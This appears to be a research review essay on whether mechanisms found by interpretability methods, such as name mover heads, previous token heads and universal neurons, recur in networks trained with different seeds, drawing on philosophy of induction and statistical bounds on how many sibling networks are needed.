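Sparse autoencoders, among the most popular tools in the field, have the same problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns to rewrite each pattern of activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of these features are easy to interpret, such as references to a particular city. But the autoencoder also starts from random weights, and Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the same network, differing only in their random seed, learned different sets of features. So if autoencoders find different features in two networks trained the same way, the difference may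 come from the autoencoders rather than the networks.

The design of the autoencoder also matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses one assumes that only a few features are active at a time and that the network represents each as a direction in its activity. Particular designs add further assumptions, so two teams that use different designs may list different features for the same network. Adding more siblings would not settle which list is better.

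### Seeds of the analysis and seeds of training

"Stable across seeds" can refer to two different experiments. Researchers may train a network several times with different seeds and check whether the mechanism appears each time, or they may train it once and repeat the analysis with different seeds. It is not always clear from a paper which experiment the researchers ran.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that makes circuit discovery less sensitive to the choice of examples. The method runs any discovery program on 1,000 random subsets of the examples. It keeps a component if nearly all of the runs include it, leaves it out if nearly all of them exclude it, and otherwise returns no verdict, in which case the component also stays out of the circuit. The method guarantees with 99.9% confidence that adding, removing or replacing up to a certain number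 of examples will not change a verdict. For the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the paper's settings allow nine such changes to a set of 100 prompts. The resulting circuit used 58% fewer connections than the ordinary one from EAP-IG and solved the task equally well.

Anani and colleagues ran their procedure 40 times for each of 100 kinds of image, using random seeds to determine which examples each run left out. The circuits from different runs had an average overlap of 0.973, where overlap is the number of components that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. (Two circuits of 100 components with this overlap share about 99.) All 40 runs examined the same trained weights, so the result shows that the procedure is repeatable but doesn't show whether a retrained network would have the same circuit. Anani and colleagues correctly present it as evidence that their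 procedure is reliable, but the appendix that reports it is headed "Stability Across Random Seeds", and a reader who saw only the heading could easily think they had compared networks trained from different seeds.

Repeatable methods are still valuable for comparing siblings because they produce less noise that could be mistaken for real differences. But a method can be perfectly repeatable and still wrong, like a program that always selects the first ten heads. A cautious method that leaves out uncertain components may also remove the ones that vary most between siblings, making the siblings look more alike than they are.

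### A test to state in advance

A study can avoid many of these problems by writing down its definition of "same mechanism" before it looks at the siblings. Suppose that a team wants to know how often networks trained by one recipe develop name mover heads like those in GPT-2 small. It could commit itself to a test like this:

1. *Describe the job, and leave out head numbers.* The network must have at least one head that attends to a name and copies it, placing that name among its top five candidates at least 90% of the time. The three main name movers in GPT-2 small would pass, and an average head would fail.
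2. *Require an effect on the answer.* Replacing what the head sends directly to the output must shrink the gap between the two names by some stated amount, say a tenth.
3. *Say which other correspondences count.* A claim about the whole circuit should also require a relation, for instance that earlier heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name. The team can record layer and time of development without requiring them to match.
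4. *Allow for doubt.* The team repeats the analysis on each network with fresh prompts and new analysis seeds. If the verdict keeps changing, it records the network as undecided.
5. *Try the test on known cases.* The test should find the mechanism in the network where researchers first described it, and should not find it in a network with random, untrained weights. Repeated trials on such cases give rough values for *d* and *f*.

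The fifth step can expose a badly chosen criterion. For example, a team might naturally require in step 2 that the network do much worse when its name movers are removed entirely. That test would find no name movers in GPT-2 small, the network in which they were first named, because backup heads take over when they are removed.

The team also needs to set its cut-offs beforehand. Zhong and colleagues describe a distance irrelevance below 0.4 as typical of pizzas and above 0.4 as typical of clocks, but they used 0.6 as the dividing line when they mapped the transition between the two. A network that measured 0.5 would be a clock by the first standard and a pizza by the second. The researchers also needed a category for networks that were neither. Of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly, only 34% arranged their numbers in circles clean enough for the comparison to apply, so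 a survey that sorted every network into clocks and pizzas would have misclassified many of the rest.

A team can also commit to both a coarse test and a detailed one, and report the pass rate for each. It might find that every sibling has some internal signal that controls the choice of name, but only half have individual heads that do the copying. Someone who wants to monitor that signal could rely on the higher rate, while someone who plans to edit particular heads would need the lower one.

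## Do mechanisms found in one network recur when only the seed changes?

Whether mechanisms recur in siblings depends on the level of detail at which researchers compare them. At about the same point in training, every Pythia sibling develops an attention head that attends to the previous token. In one size of GPT-2, only about one neuron in eighty has a close counterpart in the siblings. Most of this evidence comes from two public sets of networks, the retrained Pythia models and the GPT-2 copies that Stanford's Mistral project (unrelated to the French company) trained from five seeds at each of two sizes.

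### Heads that nearly every network develops

Biderman and colleagues report that Catherine Olsson's team found in 2022 that induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, form abruptly and early in training. Trott says that models of various sizes develop them, relying on that team's work and a 2024 study by Singh and colleagues.

Models of different sizes give only indirect evidence about seeds, because each size is a separate recipe, often with a single trained network. But each of those networks also had its own random start. If chance often prevented induction heads from forming, a survey across sizes would have found networks without them. The recurrence rate is therefore probably close to 100%, though this is inferred, not counted across siblings. Two siblings that both have induction heads could still have different numbers of them in different layers, or rely on them to different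 degrees. Researchers still disagree about how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

Trott directly compared previous token heads, the usual partners of induction heads, across seeds. He examined nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, for a total of 36 networks. He gave them ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. At 16 points in training, he computed the average share of each head's attention that goes from a token to the one immediately before it.

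At all four sizes, the highest-scoring head's share jumped at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens and less than 1% of the way through training. A single curve that depended only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation across all 36 networks. The trajectories of two siblings had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for networks of different sizes.

These correlations are a little weaker as evidence than they look, because any two curves that start low, jump at about the same time and level off will correlate strongly. The timing is also coarse, since EleutherAI saved the early Pythia checkpoints at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, and heads that formed a hundred steps apart could appear to have formed together. Still, formation times could easily have differed tenfold between seeds, and they did not.

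The heads' location varied more. In the 14-million-weight model, the strongest previous token head was in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Trott suggests that training may have several "attractors", stable arrangements that it tends to fall into. Across model sizes, the heads' depth showed little consistent pattern, apart from some sign of a peak in the middle layers. When Trott used a different measure, comparing a head's attention to the previous token with its attention to the current one, the timing results held up but the location results did not.

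Trott measured attention patterns, not effects on output, so his result establishes only that an attention pattern recurs.

### Heads that settle the meaning of a word

"Lamb" means meat in "the marinated lamb" and an animal in "the friendly lamb". In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that carry information from the modifier to the ambiguous noun. They used 504 pairs of sentences for which people had rated how closely related the two meanings were. For each network, they measured the distance between its internal representations of the noun in the two sentences, then calculated how much of the variation in the human ratings these distances explained. The figure was 15% for the released Pythia model with 14 million weights and 52% for the one with 410 million.

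In the smaller network, one head in layer 3 gave an average of 76% of its attention from the noun to the modifier. This share rose during training at about the same time as the network's score. When Rivière and Trott disabled the heads they had identified, the score fell, which is evidence that those heads affected the score in this network.

Rivière and Trott then repeated part of the analysis on nine versions of the smaller network trained with different seeds, at all 154 saved checkpoints. In every seed the scores changed sharply at similar points, and the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half of the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. They did not disable heads in these versions, so their seed comparison, like Trott's, covers only timing and attention.

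This may not be a second confirmation that timing recurs and location varies. In these sentences the modifier always comes immediately before the noun, so an ordinary previous token head would look like a head for word meanings. Rivière and Trott tested for this in the released networks by putting other words in between, as in "tense kind of atmosphere", and the heads in the small network did poorly. The comparison across seeds, however, used the original sentences. It also covered nine seeds of the same Pythia model and found the same two layers, so the heads may be the ones Trott found.

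### One task in six networks

Neither of those comparisons intervened on the siblings. He and colleagues did, using indirect object identification, the task for which Wang and colleagues described 26 heads in GPT-2 small. They tested OpenAI's GPT-2 small and the five Stanford copies of it. Their measure is the smallest number of heads that can switch a network's answer:

1. Take a base prompt, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and a donor prompt that differs only in the repeated name. The right answer is Mary for the first and John for the second.
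2. Run both prompts. Then run the base prompt again, but give a chosen set of heads the outputs they had at the last token of the donor prompt.
3. Count a success if the network now prefers John.
4. Repeat this for 2,048 pairs of prompts to get the set's success rate. The circuit size at a threshold of 0.9 is the number of heads in the smallest set that succeeds more than 90% of the time.

For each network, the team shortlisted the 14 most influential heads and tried every subset of them. They also tried each head alone and all 10,296 pairs of heads in the network, to check that the shortlist had not missed a smaller circuit. All six networks solve the ordinary task at least 98.9% of the time.

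| Network | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed at 0.9 | Heads needed at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Stanford, seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Stanford, seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Stanford, seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Stanford, seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
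| Stanford, seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

GPT-2 small needs three heads at the lower threshold, while each of the five siblings needs two. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the seed, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 small by a different recipe. The Stanford team used an open collection of web text in place of OpenAI's unreleased one, and their networks also scale attention differently in each layer. The difference in the number of heads could come from the recipe or from chance in OpenAI's only public run, and one run isn't enough to tell which. A researcher who used GPT-2 small, the most studied network in the field, to predict the siblings' circuits would have got the number of heads wrong in all five.

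The five siblings are very similar at 0.9. In each, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads is sufficient, and it consists of a head in layer 8 and a head in layer 9 or 10 (counting layers from 0). GPT-2 small's set instead contains three of the four S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8. The later head in each sibling's pair is at the depth where GPT-2 small has its name movers, so the siblings may divide the work between a head that steers and a head that copies. This is only a guess, because the test identifies which heads suffice but not what each one does.

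At a threshold of 0.95, two heads are enough for three of the siblings, while the other two siblings need three heads. Much of this apparent difference in mechanism comes from the choice of threshold. The best pair's success rate ranges from 90.5% to 97.5% across the siblings, so any threshold within that range splits them into two groups. Two siblings only just passed at 0.9, so a threshold of 0.91 would also have split them.

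He and colleagues also followed the network with seed 21 through training. Its best pair of heads succeeded 95.8% of the time at step 200,000, stayed near 94% for the next three checkpoints and reached 96.3% at the end. At a 95% threshold, its circuit therefore went from two heads to three and back to two, while its accuracy on the task stayed above 98%. A single network can thus cross the same threshold that separates networks trained from different seeds. GPT-2 small's difference from these networks depends much less on the threshold, because its best pair succeeds less than half the time and any threshold from 47% to 90% would require a third head.

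The method covers only the last stage of the computation. It exchanges what heads produce at the last token, so it can't show whether the siblings detect the repeated name with the same kinds of duplicate token and induction heads as GPT-2 small. It also doesn't show whether they have backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues guessed resulted from dropout.

### Comparing every head in a network

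All these studies began with a behaviour and looked for the heads behind it, which may favour mechanisms that are easy to find. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all the heads instead. They trained 1,210 small GPT-style transformers in 26 versions, varying the number of layers (2, 4, 8 or 12), the number of heads, the optimizer and whether the network had MLPs. They used 50 seeds for each of the 24 shallower versions and five for each of the two 12-layer versions, which have GPT-2 small's dimensions.

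To measure how stable a head is, Bali and colleagues recorded how strongly each token attended to each earlier one on 100 prompts. They used cosine similarity to compare these attention patterns with those of every head in the same layer of a sibling. Attention scores are never negative, so the similarity runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same pattern. They kept the best match, repeated the search in each of the other siblings, and averaged the results. Because they searched the whole layer, the way each network numbers its heads doesn't affect the result.

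In a network with 8 layers of 8 heads, average stability across seeds was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. The drop was larger in deeper networks. In networks with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through. GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads are at about this depth, so the well-known indirect object identification circuit depends on heads from the region where networks trained from different seeds usually differ most.

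A score of 0.70 is an average over heads with close matches and heads without them, so it does not mean that 70% of heads recur. It is also unclear what score two unrelated heads would get, since many heads share generic patterns, such as attending mostly to the first token. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers tend to resemble their neighbours, while heads in the middle layers are more distinctive. A head that resembles its neighbours has several chances of finding a good match in a sibling network, so redundancy may explain part of the stability of these layers. The scores also fell sharply as prompts lengthened from 5 tokens to 50.

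Some of the instability could also come from heads that were still forming, since the shallower networks saw only 2 billion tokens, which is about when previous token heads first appear in Pythia. Short training can't be the whole explanation, because the 12-layer networks saw 9 billion tokens and also had a dip in the middle.

The choice of optimizer considerably affected how stable heads were across seeds. Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of networks with Adam, a standard optimizer, and with AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the deeper networks and in all the networks without MLPs, and it hardly changed the quality of the networks' predictions. Designers therefore have some control over how often heads recur.

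Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, was more stable across siblings than the heads that write to it. This fits the idea that siblings arrive at similar information through different heads. However, the team used different similarity measures for the stream and the heads, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

More worryingly, in deeper layers the unstable heads seemed to matter more to the network's predictions than the stable ones. If so, the heads most worth explaining in one network are the least likely to recur in networks trained from other seeds. But Bali and colleagues describe the correlations within each layer as small and somewhat noisy, so for now this is only a hint.

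### Individual neurons

GPT-2 small has 144 heads but nearly 37,000 MLP neurons, so neurons allow a much finer comparison. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, examined the Stanford copies of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. The small ones are the same five networks that He and colleagues tested, so the two studies give different information about the same networks.

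They ran 100 million tokens through the networks and recorded each neuron's activity. For each neuron in the first network, they found the neuron in each of the four siblings whose activity correlated most with its own, and averaged the four correlations. With so many neurons to choose from, some correlation would arise by chance, so they computed the same average after randomly mixing together the neurons of each layer in the siblings, and subtracted it. They called a neuron universal if the remainder was above 0.5, but acknowledged that this threshold is arbitrary.

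In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed the test for universality. The share was about the same in a Pythia model with 160 million weights but 4.2% in GPT-2 small, which surprised Gurnee and colleagues. The share of neurons that recur can therefore differ severalfold between recipes. Gurnee and colleagues regarded networks that differ only in seed as the most favourable case for finding universal neurons, so they expected networks with larger differences to share fewer.

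A neuron with a close match in one sibling usually had one in the others. The best of a neuron's four correlations was on average only 0.05 above the worst. The universal neurons tended to have functions that a person can describe. One is active when the previous token contains a comma, some respond to a particular letter, and another responds to medical text. One lowers the probability of every number from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years. A few can effectively switch off an attention head by making it attend to the first token. Universal neurons mostly had large weights and were rarely active.

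Siblings may share more of what they know than Gurnee and colleagues' figure of 1% to 5% suggests, because one network may use a single neuron to represent a topic while another spreads the same information over dozens. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work in which different networks learned the same small subspaces but divided them differently among individual neurons. Given the low figure, a claim about a particular neuron will usually fail in a sibling, but a claim about the information might still hold.

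*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) follows universal neurons through the training of five GPT-2 networks. They appeared early and became more numerous, especially in the deeper layers, and over 80% of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Disabling them made the networks' predictions significantly worse, and those in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the output.

### Siblings that took a different route

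Some studies report individual seeds that departed from the rest. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a circuit in small transformers that learn to match opening and closing brackets, in which attention in layer 1 specializes in finding the matching bracket. One additional seed reached comparable accuracy on brackets that were far apart, but its specialized attention was in layer 0. In an appendix, the paper leaves open whether the solution is unique. Estimating how often the main circuit recurs would require counting such exceptions alongside the successes.

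He and colleagues trained 30 very small recurrent networks to track whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence was odd or even. Each network read the sequence one symbol at a time and kept its memory in six hidden units. All 30 solved the task perfectly. They then measured how many hidden units they had to copy from a donor run to switch a network's answer more than 90% of the time. They had to copy two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A researcher who had studied only one of these networks would most likely have reported a three-unit mechanism, which would have been wrong for 11 of the 30.

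*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four seeds of a small language model, using maps of how the model's parts respond to different patterns in text. The maps had very similar overall shapes, and each had a feature that the paper calls the spacing fin. But the fin developed differently across seeds. A group of tokens split off from the main body of the map during training in seeds 1 and 2, but not in seeds 3 and 4. The paper examines seed 1 much more closely than the others and does not identify what caused the difference.

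### What recurs, and how firmly

On the whole, what the parts of sibling networks do, and when those parts form, varies less than where they are. The clearest example is Pythia, where previous token heads appear at about the same step in every seed but in varying layers. The spacing fin is an exception for timing, since all four networks ended up with it after different histories. Location is also sometimes consistent. In each of the Stanford copies of GPT-2 small, one half of the sufficient pair is in layer 8. When Bali and colleagues searched a whole sibling for each head's match, they usually found it in the same layer, though matches for heads from the middle layers were often in a neighbouring one. Location therefore seems to recur approximately, so it is much safer to claim that a mechanism is around the middle of a network than to name its layer.

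Mechanisms closely tied to the training objective also recur more than incidental ones. Looking at the previous token, the unit the model works with, helps with almost any prediction about the next, so training rewards it in every network. Trott adds that the most promising candidates for recurrence have functions defined in terms of tokens instead of concepts that people bring to the model. By contrast, the training objective does very little to determine which single neuron should respond to a topic, and most neurons have no close counterpart in other networks.

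The recurrent networks trained only to track odd and even counts differed in how many units carried the answer, which is a problem for a simple version of this idea. The transformers trained to match brackets also differed from one another. Being close to the objective seems to make it likely that every sibling will do a job, but not to determine how the job is divided among parts. Researchers have also mostly judged closeness after learning which mechanisms recur. A stronger test would rank mechanisms by how much training should reward them before examining the siblings.

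The ordering may also reflect how strictly each mechanism was tested. Previous token heads were highly recurrent on a loose test, which required only that some head in the network attend a certain way. Neurons were mostly non-recurrent on a strict test, which required a single matching neuron with very similar activity over 100 million tokens. If Gurnee and colleagues had checked only whether each sibling had some neuron that responds to commas, the rate would presumably have been much higher. Trott's rate would have been lower if he had required the heads to be in the same layer. Separating real differences in recurrence from differences in strictness would require a study that applied comparable tests to several mechanisms in the same siblings.

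### Across sizes, and the lack of large siblings

Researchers have compared circuits across sizes more often than across seeds, because developers release models in several sizes but rarely retrain one with a new seed. In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits, including one for making verbs agree with their subjects, through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. Trott reports that the circuits developed in fairly similar ways at every size. Biderman and colleagues say the high-level mechanisms were consistent but not all of the details were, which fits the comparisons across seeds.

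Studies of this kind usually have one network per size, so they can't show whether a discrepancy comes from the size or the seed. He and colleagues had this problem when they applied their test to larger models trained to follow instructions. Three models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights, all recalled the capitals of countries almost perfectly. Switching the answer took three attention heads in the smallest model, two in the middle one and three in the largest. The number doesn't rise or fall steadily with size, so the differences may be due to chance, but there are no versions of these models trained from other seeds to check this.

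It is unclear whether larger networks should be more alike or less. Under the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, models converge on similar internal representations as they get larger and train on more data. Trott found some support for this in Pythia models, where the timing of previous token heads matched more closely between larger models of different sizes than between smaller ones. Bali and colleagues' results seem to point the other way, since siblings differed more in the middle layers when the networks were deeper. These findings do not strictly conflict, because Trott compared when heads form and Bali and colleagues compared what they attend to. Both studies covered only small networks, so extending either trend to a model thousands of times larger would be a guess.

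The largest siblings in any of these comparisons are the Pythia models with 410 million weights, and Trott measured only their attention patterns. The largest siblings on which He and colleagues tested interventions were GPT-2 small models, with 124 million weights. They also tested models of up to 7.6 billion weights, but only one network per recipe. Other researchers have trained ten 7-billion-weight networks from different starting weights, which would allow a much better test if the checkpoints became public. Until someone does that kind of comparison, the recurrence rate of any mechanism in a large language model is unknown, even for induction heads, though a high rate is the most plausible guess for them.

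## How much can one network show, and how many more are needed?

For most networks that people want to understand, nobody outside the developer has a second network trained the same way to compare. A researcher who finds a mechanism in one of these networks has to decide how far to expect it in others that the same training would produce. John Stuart Mill raised the same difficulty in general terms in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843). When a chemist announces the properties of a newly discovered substance after examining one sample, we expect every other sample to have them. If we hesitate, it is because we suspect the experiment was careless, not because one sample is too few. But even if every crow ever seen has been black, one reliable witness who caught a grey crow in an unexplored region would overturn the rule that all crows are black. Mill thought that anyone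 who could explain why one example is enough in the first case and so many are not enough in the second had solved the problem of induction.

Mill argued that a lack of exceptions supports a rule only if we have reason to think we would have met any exceptions that existed. Europeans believed for thousands of years that all swans were white, and every swan they knew of was, but they had no reason to think they would have met the black swans of Australia. The evidence is even weaker for claims about other networks trained the same way as GPT-2 small. OpenAI has released only one network from that recipe, so we could not have come across another that lacked name mover heads.

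### Bismuth and wax

The philosopher of science John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, answers Mill with two inferences that have the same form. Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples of wax do. Chemistry textbooks routinely rely on inferences like the first, but the second is unsafe because of a difference between the materials. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which need not melt at the same temperature.

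Norton calls the fact that licenses an inference its material postulate. He thinks every good induction has one, whether or not the scientist is aware of it. Mill based all inductions on one principle, that the course of nature is uniform. Norton objects that most aspects of the world are not uniform, so the principle has to specify which ones are, which turns it into a collection of particular facts.

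How well one network represents others trained the same way depends on the trait. In every Pythia sibling that Trott examined, at least one head learned to attend to the previous token, so any one of them would have been a good guide to the others on this trait. But most neurons in the GPT-2 copies have no close counterpart in the other copies, so a researcher who described one neuron usually wouldn't find it in another copy.

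What one network can show about its siblings also depends on how a researcher describes the trait. Norton discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" to mean green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but we expect emeralds to go on being green. Suppose that the fifth head in some layer of a network copies names. This fits both the claim that every sibling has a head that copies names and the claim that the fifth head of that layer copies names in every sibling. We expect only the first to hold because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, a fact about transformers that we could not learn from the form of the inference.

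According to *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?*, which defends Norton, the philosopher Thomas Kelly thinks the natural way to attack Norton's theory is to find a case where people seem to reason well from instances without knowing any relevant local facts. Interpretability researchers are often in that position. Someone who finds a new type of mechanism in a new architecture has no earlier results about similar mechanisms to consult, yet the finding should still raise our expectation somewhat that sibling networks have the mechanism too. How much it should do so depends on how much siblings vary in traits of this sort, which we don't know.

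### Bags of marbles

In 1955 Goodman illustrated this kind of knowledge with bags of coloured marbles. Suppose you have emptied several bags, and some held only black marbles and the rest only white ones. If you then draw one black marble from a new bag, you can be fairly sure that the others in it are black. If each of the earlier bags had held a mixture, you could infer very little from the same draw. Goodman called what you learned from the earlier bags an *overhypothesis*, a belief about how much the marbles within any bag vary.

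*Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) holds that nobody can learn from examples without overhypotheses and that some of these must be innate. It offers a statistical model of how learners acquire the rest. Children seem to have an overhypothesis about words. The textbook chapter *Hierarchical generalization* explains that even young children extend a new word to things of the same shape more readily than to things of the same colour or texture, which makes sense because objects of one kind tend to share a shape.

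For trained networks, each bag stands for one mechanism and one training recipe, and each marble is a network trained with that recipe, with or without the mechanism. The recurrence rate is the fraction of networks in the bag that have the mechanism. Dissecting one network is like drawing one marble.

### One case in numbers

To see how much the overhypothesis matters, we can describe our beliefs about the recurrence rate *r*, before we have seen any network, with a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. Its density is proportional to *r*^(*a*−1) × (1−*r*)^(*b*−1) for *r* between 0 and 1, and its mean is *a*/(*a*+*b*). Each network with the mechanism adds 1 to *a*, and each one without it adds 1 to *b*. After one positive case the mean is therefore (*a*+1)/(*a*+*b*+1), which is also the probability that the next sibling will have the mechanism.

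| Prior belief | What it assumes about the rate | Mean before | After one positive | After five positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 10) | Probably near a half | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Beta(1, 1) | Any rate is equally likely | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | Probably near 0 or near 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

All three researchers start out expecting the mechanism in half of the siblings, and all three see the same network, but they reach very different conclusions. After this one positive case, the third researcher, who reasons like the chemist, is 81% sure that the rate is above 0.9. The second is 19% sure of this, and the first is almost certain that the rate is not that high.

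The third researcher's confidence also disappears if the next sibling lacks the mechanism. All three means then return to 0.50. Little has changed for the first researcher, but the third now has Beta(1.1, 1.1), which is almost flat, and can no longer assume that siblings agree.

Choosing between these priors takes evidence from other bags. In a course exercise from Graz University of Technology in Austria, students estimate *a* and *b* first from ten all-white bags and ten all-black ones, then from twenty bags that are each half white and half black. After each estimate, they judge the contents of a new bag from which one black marble has been drawn. The all-white and all-black bags give small values of *a* and *b*, and the mixed bags give large ones. An interpretability researcher would estimate *a* and *b* from earlier seed sweeps of similar mechanisms.

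Few such sweeps exist so far, and deciding what counts as "similar" takes some judgement. Previous token heads appeared in every Pythia sibling, but a prior based on them would overestimate how often S-inhibition heads recur, since siblings tend to differ most in the middle layers. A prior based on single neurons would underestimate how often either kind of head recurs.

Researchers can also easily count the discovery twice. In most sweeps, they find a mechanism in one network and then look for it in the siblings. If mechanisms found this way recurred in 70% of siblings on average, 70% is already the estimate for a new mechanism of the same kind. Adding 1 to *a* for the new discovery would inflate that estimate, because the earlier mechanisms were also each found in one network first.

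### Counting siblings

A researcher who trains siblings does not need a prior. Suppose the researcher tests *n* siblings and all of them have the mechanism. If the true recurrence rate is *r*, the chance of this result is *r*^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives 0.05^(1/*n*). At any lower rate, the result would happen less than 5% of the time, so this value is a 95% lower bound on the recurrence rate. The table also gives the bound when exactly one sibling lacks the mechanism, which takes a slightly longer calculation.

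| Siblings tested | Lower bound if all have it | Lower bound if all but one have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The number of networks needed depends on the claim. If every network tested shows the result, five are just about enough to support the claim that most networks trained the same way would show it. It takes 29 to support the claim for at least 90% of such networks, 59 for at least 95%, and 299 for at least 99%. Pretraining 59 networks the size of the MultiBERTs, one after another, would take about nine months on the chips that Sellam and colleagues used.

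With a single sibling the bound is 0.05, while the most optimistic prior above gave a mean of 0.92 after a single case. The whole difference comes from background knowledge. Someone who finds a mechanism in one network and describes it as general is relying on an overhypothesis, and it would help readers to know which one.

The number of publicly available siblings limits what anyone can currently show. He et al. found that two heads were enough to switch the answer more than 90% of the time in all five Stanford copies of GPT-2 small, which gives a lower bound of 0.55 for that recipe. Trott had nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, which gives a lower bound of 0.72 for each size. Pooling his 36 networks would raise the bound to 0.92, but that requires treating four recipes as one population. A trait shared by all 25 MultiBERTs would have a lower bound of 0.89.

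A small sweep can refute the claim that nearly all of a recipe's networks share a mechanism much more easily than it can establish it. If a mechanism forms in half of the networks, a sample of five will include at least one without it 97% of the time. If it forms in 80% of them, all five will still have it about a third of the time.

The network in which a researcher discovered the mechanism should not count towards *n*. Suppose that every network has one quirk out of a hundred equally likely ones. A researcher who dissects any network will find a quirk, but only 1% of the other networks trained the same way will share it. Counting the discovery as one success in one trial (*n* = 1) would give a lower bound of 5% on the share of networks with that quirk, which would be wrong whichever network the researcher had picked.

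The table also assumes that the test never misses the mechanism. If the test misses it in a fifth of the networks that have it, 25 siblings that all have it would all test positive only 0.4% of the time.

The inference from siblings to recipe has its own material postulate. Norton points out that in a controlled trial, the device that randomly assigned subjects to groups justifies the inference. In a seed sweep, the random-number generator justifies it. Nobody chose the starting weights, so the siblings are a fair sample of what the recipe produces. They stop being a fair sample if someone selects among them, for instance by discarding runs that trained badly. Van der Wal and colleagues kept the two Pythia runs that went wrong, so their set is a fairer sample than it would have been without them.

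### A thousand prompts are still one network

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences. This is excellent evidence about GPT-2 small, but for a claim about all networks trained the same way, the sample size is still one. Treating repeated measurements on one subject as if they came from separate subjects is a mistake ecologists call pseudoreplication. It is easy to make in interpretability because prompts cost almost nothing, while training runs can cost a great deal.

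*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned several large open models to reason in Greek. Before fine-tuning, one of them produced no Greek reasoning in 1,000 attempts, even when the question was in Greek. When an event never occurs in *n* attempts, the usual shortcut is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on its rate at about 3/*n*, here 0.3%. This bound applies only to that model on questions of this sort. A thousand more attempts would tighten it but would add no evidence about other models trained the same way.

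The same researchers then trained one fine-tuning configuration three times, changing only the seed. The three networks scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, compared with a margin of error of about ±3.4 points from the limited number of questions.

If ±3.4 stands for two standard errors, the questions contribute an error of about 1.7 points and the seed contributes 4.4. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total for one network and 1,000 questions is roughly 4.7 points. Asking 100,000 questions would reduce the total only to 4.4. Training two more networks and asking all three the original 1,000 questions would reduce it to about 3.1.

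The control run overturned five conclusions that the researchers had already written down. They had built five new sets of training data to fix a loss of accuracy, and had interpreted differences between these sets that were smaller than the 7.7-point range between identical runs. One accuracy effect survived, a 6.9-point difference between two ways of organizing the training. It is also smaller than 7.7 points, but they had estimated it from 15 separately trained networks instead of one pair.

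They also calculated how many seeds a proper comparison would need. Detecting a difference Δ between two recipes with 90% power at the 5% significance level takes about 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)² networks per recipe, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. With σ at 4.4, that is about 11 seeds per recipe for a difference of 6.3 points, the largest effect they considered, and about 40 for a difference of 3.2 points, both of which exceeded their budget.

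These figures are less certain than they look, because three runs are too few to estimate σ precisely. The 95% interval for σ runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the true spread could be half the estimate or six times as large. The comparison with the question error is uncertain for the same reason, and it comes from one model family.

Some traits barely changed with the seed. All three networks reasoned in Greek essentially every time, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. Some of this stability is trivial, because a trait already at 100% can't rise, but length could have varied in either direction and hardly did. A claim about the reasoning length this training recipe produces might therefore need only a few networks, while a claim about accuracy would need dozens. Similarly, Trott found that attention heads behaved almost identically across his ten stories,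 so ten more stories would have taught him less than one more seed.

### When siblings split into two groups

Norton's licence for generalising about bismuth is that samples of an element are generally alike, but there are exceptions. Sulphur, for example, solidifies in different forms that melt at different temperatures. Similarly, a training recipe can produce two distinct kinds of network with few in between, and the average then describes neither kind.

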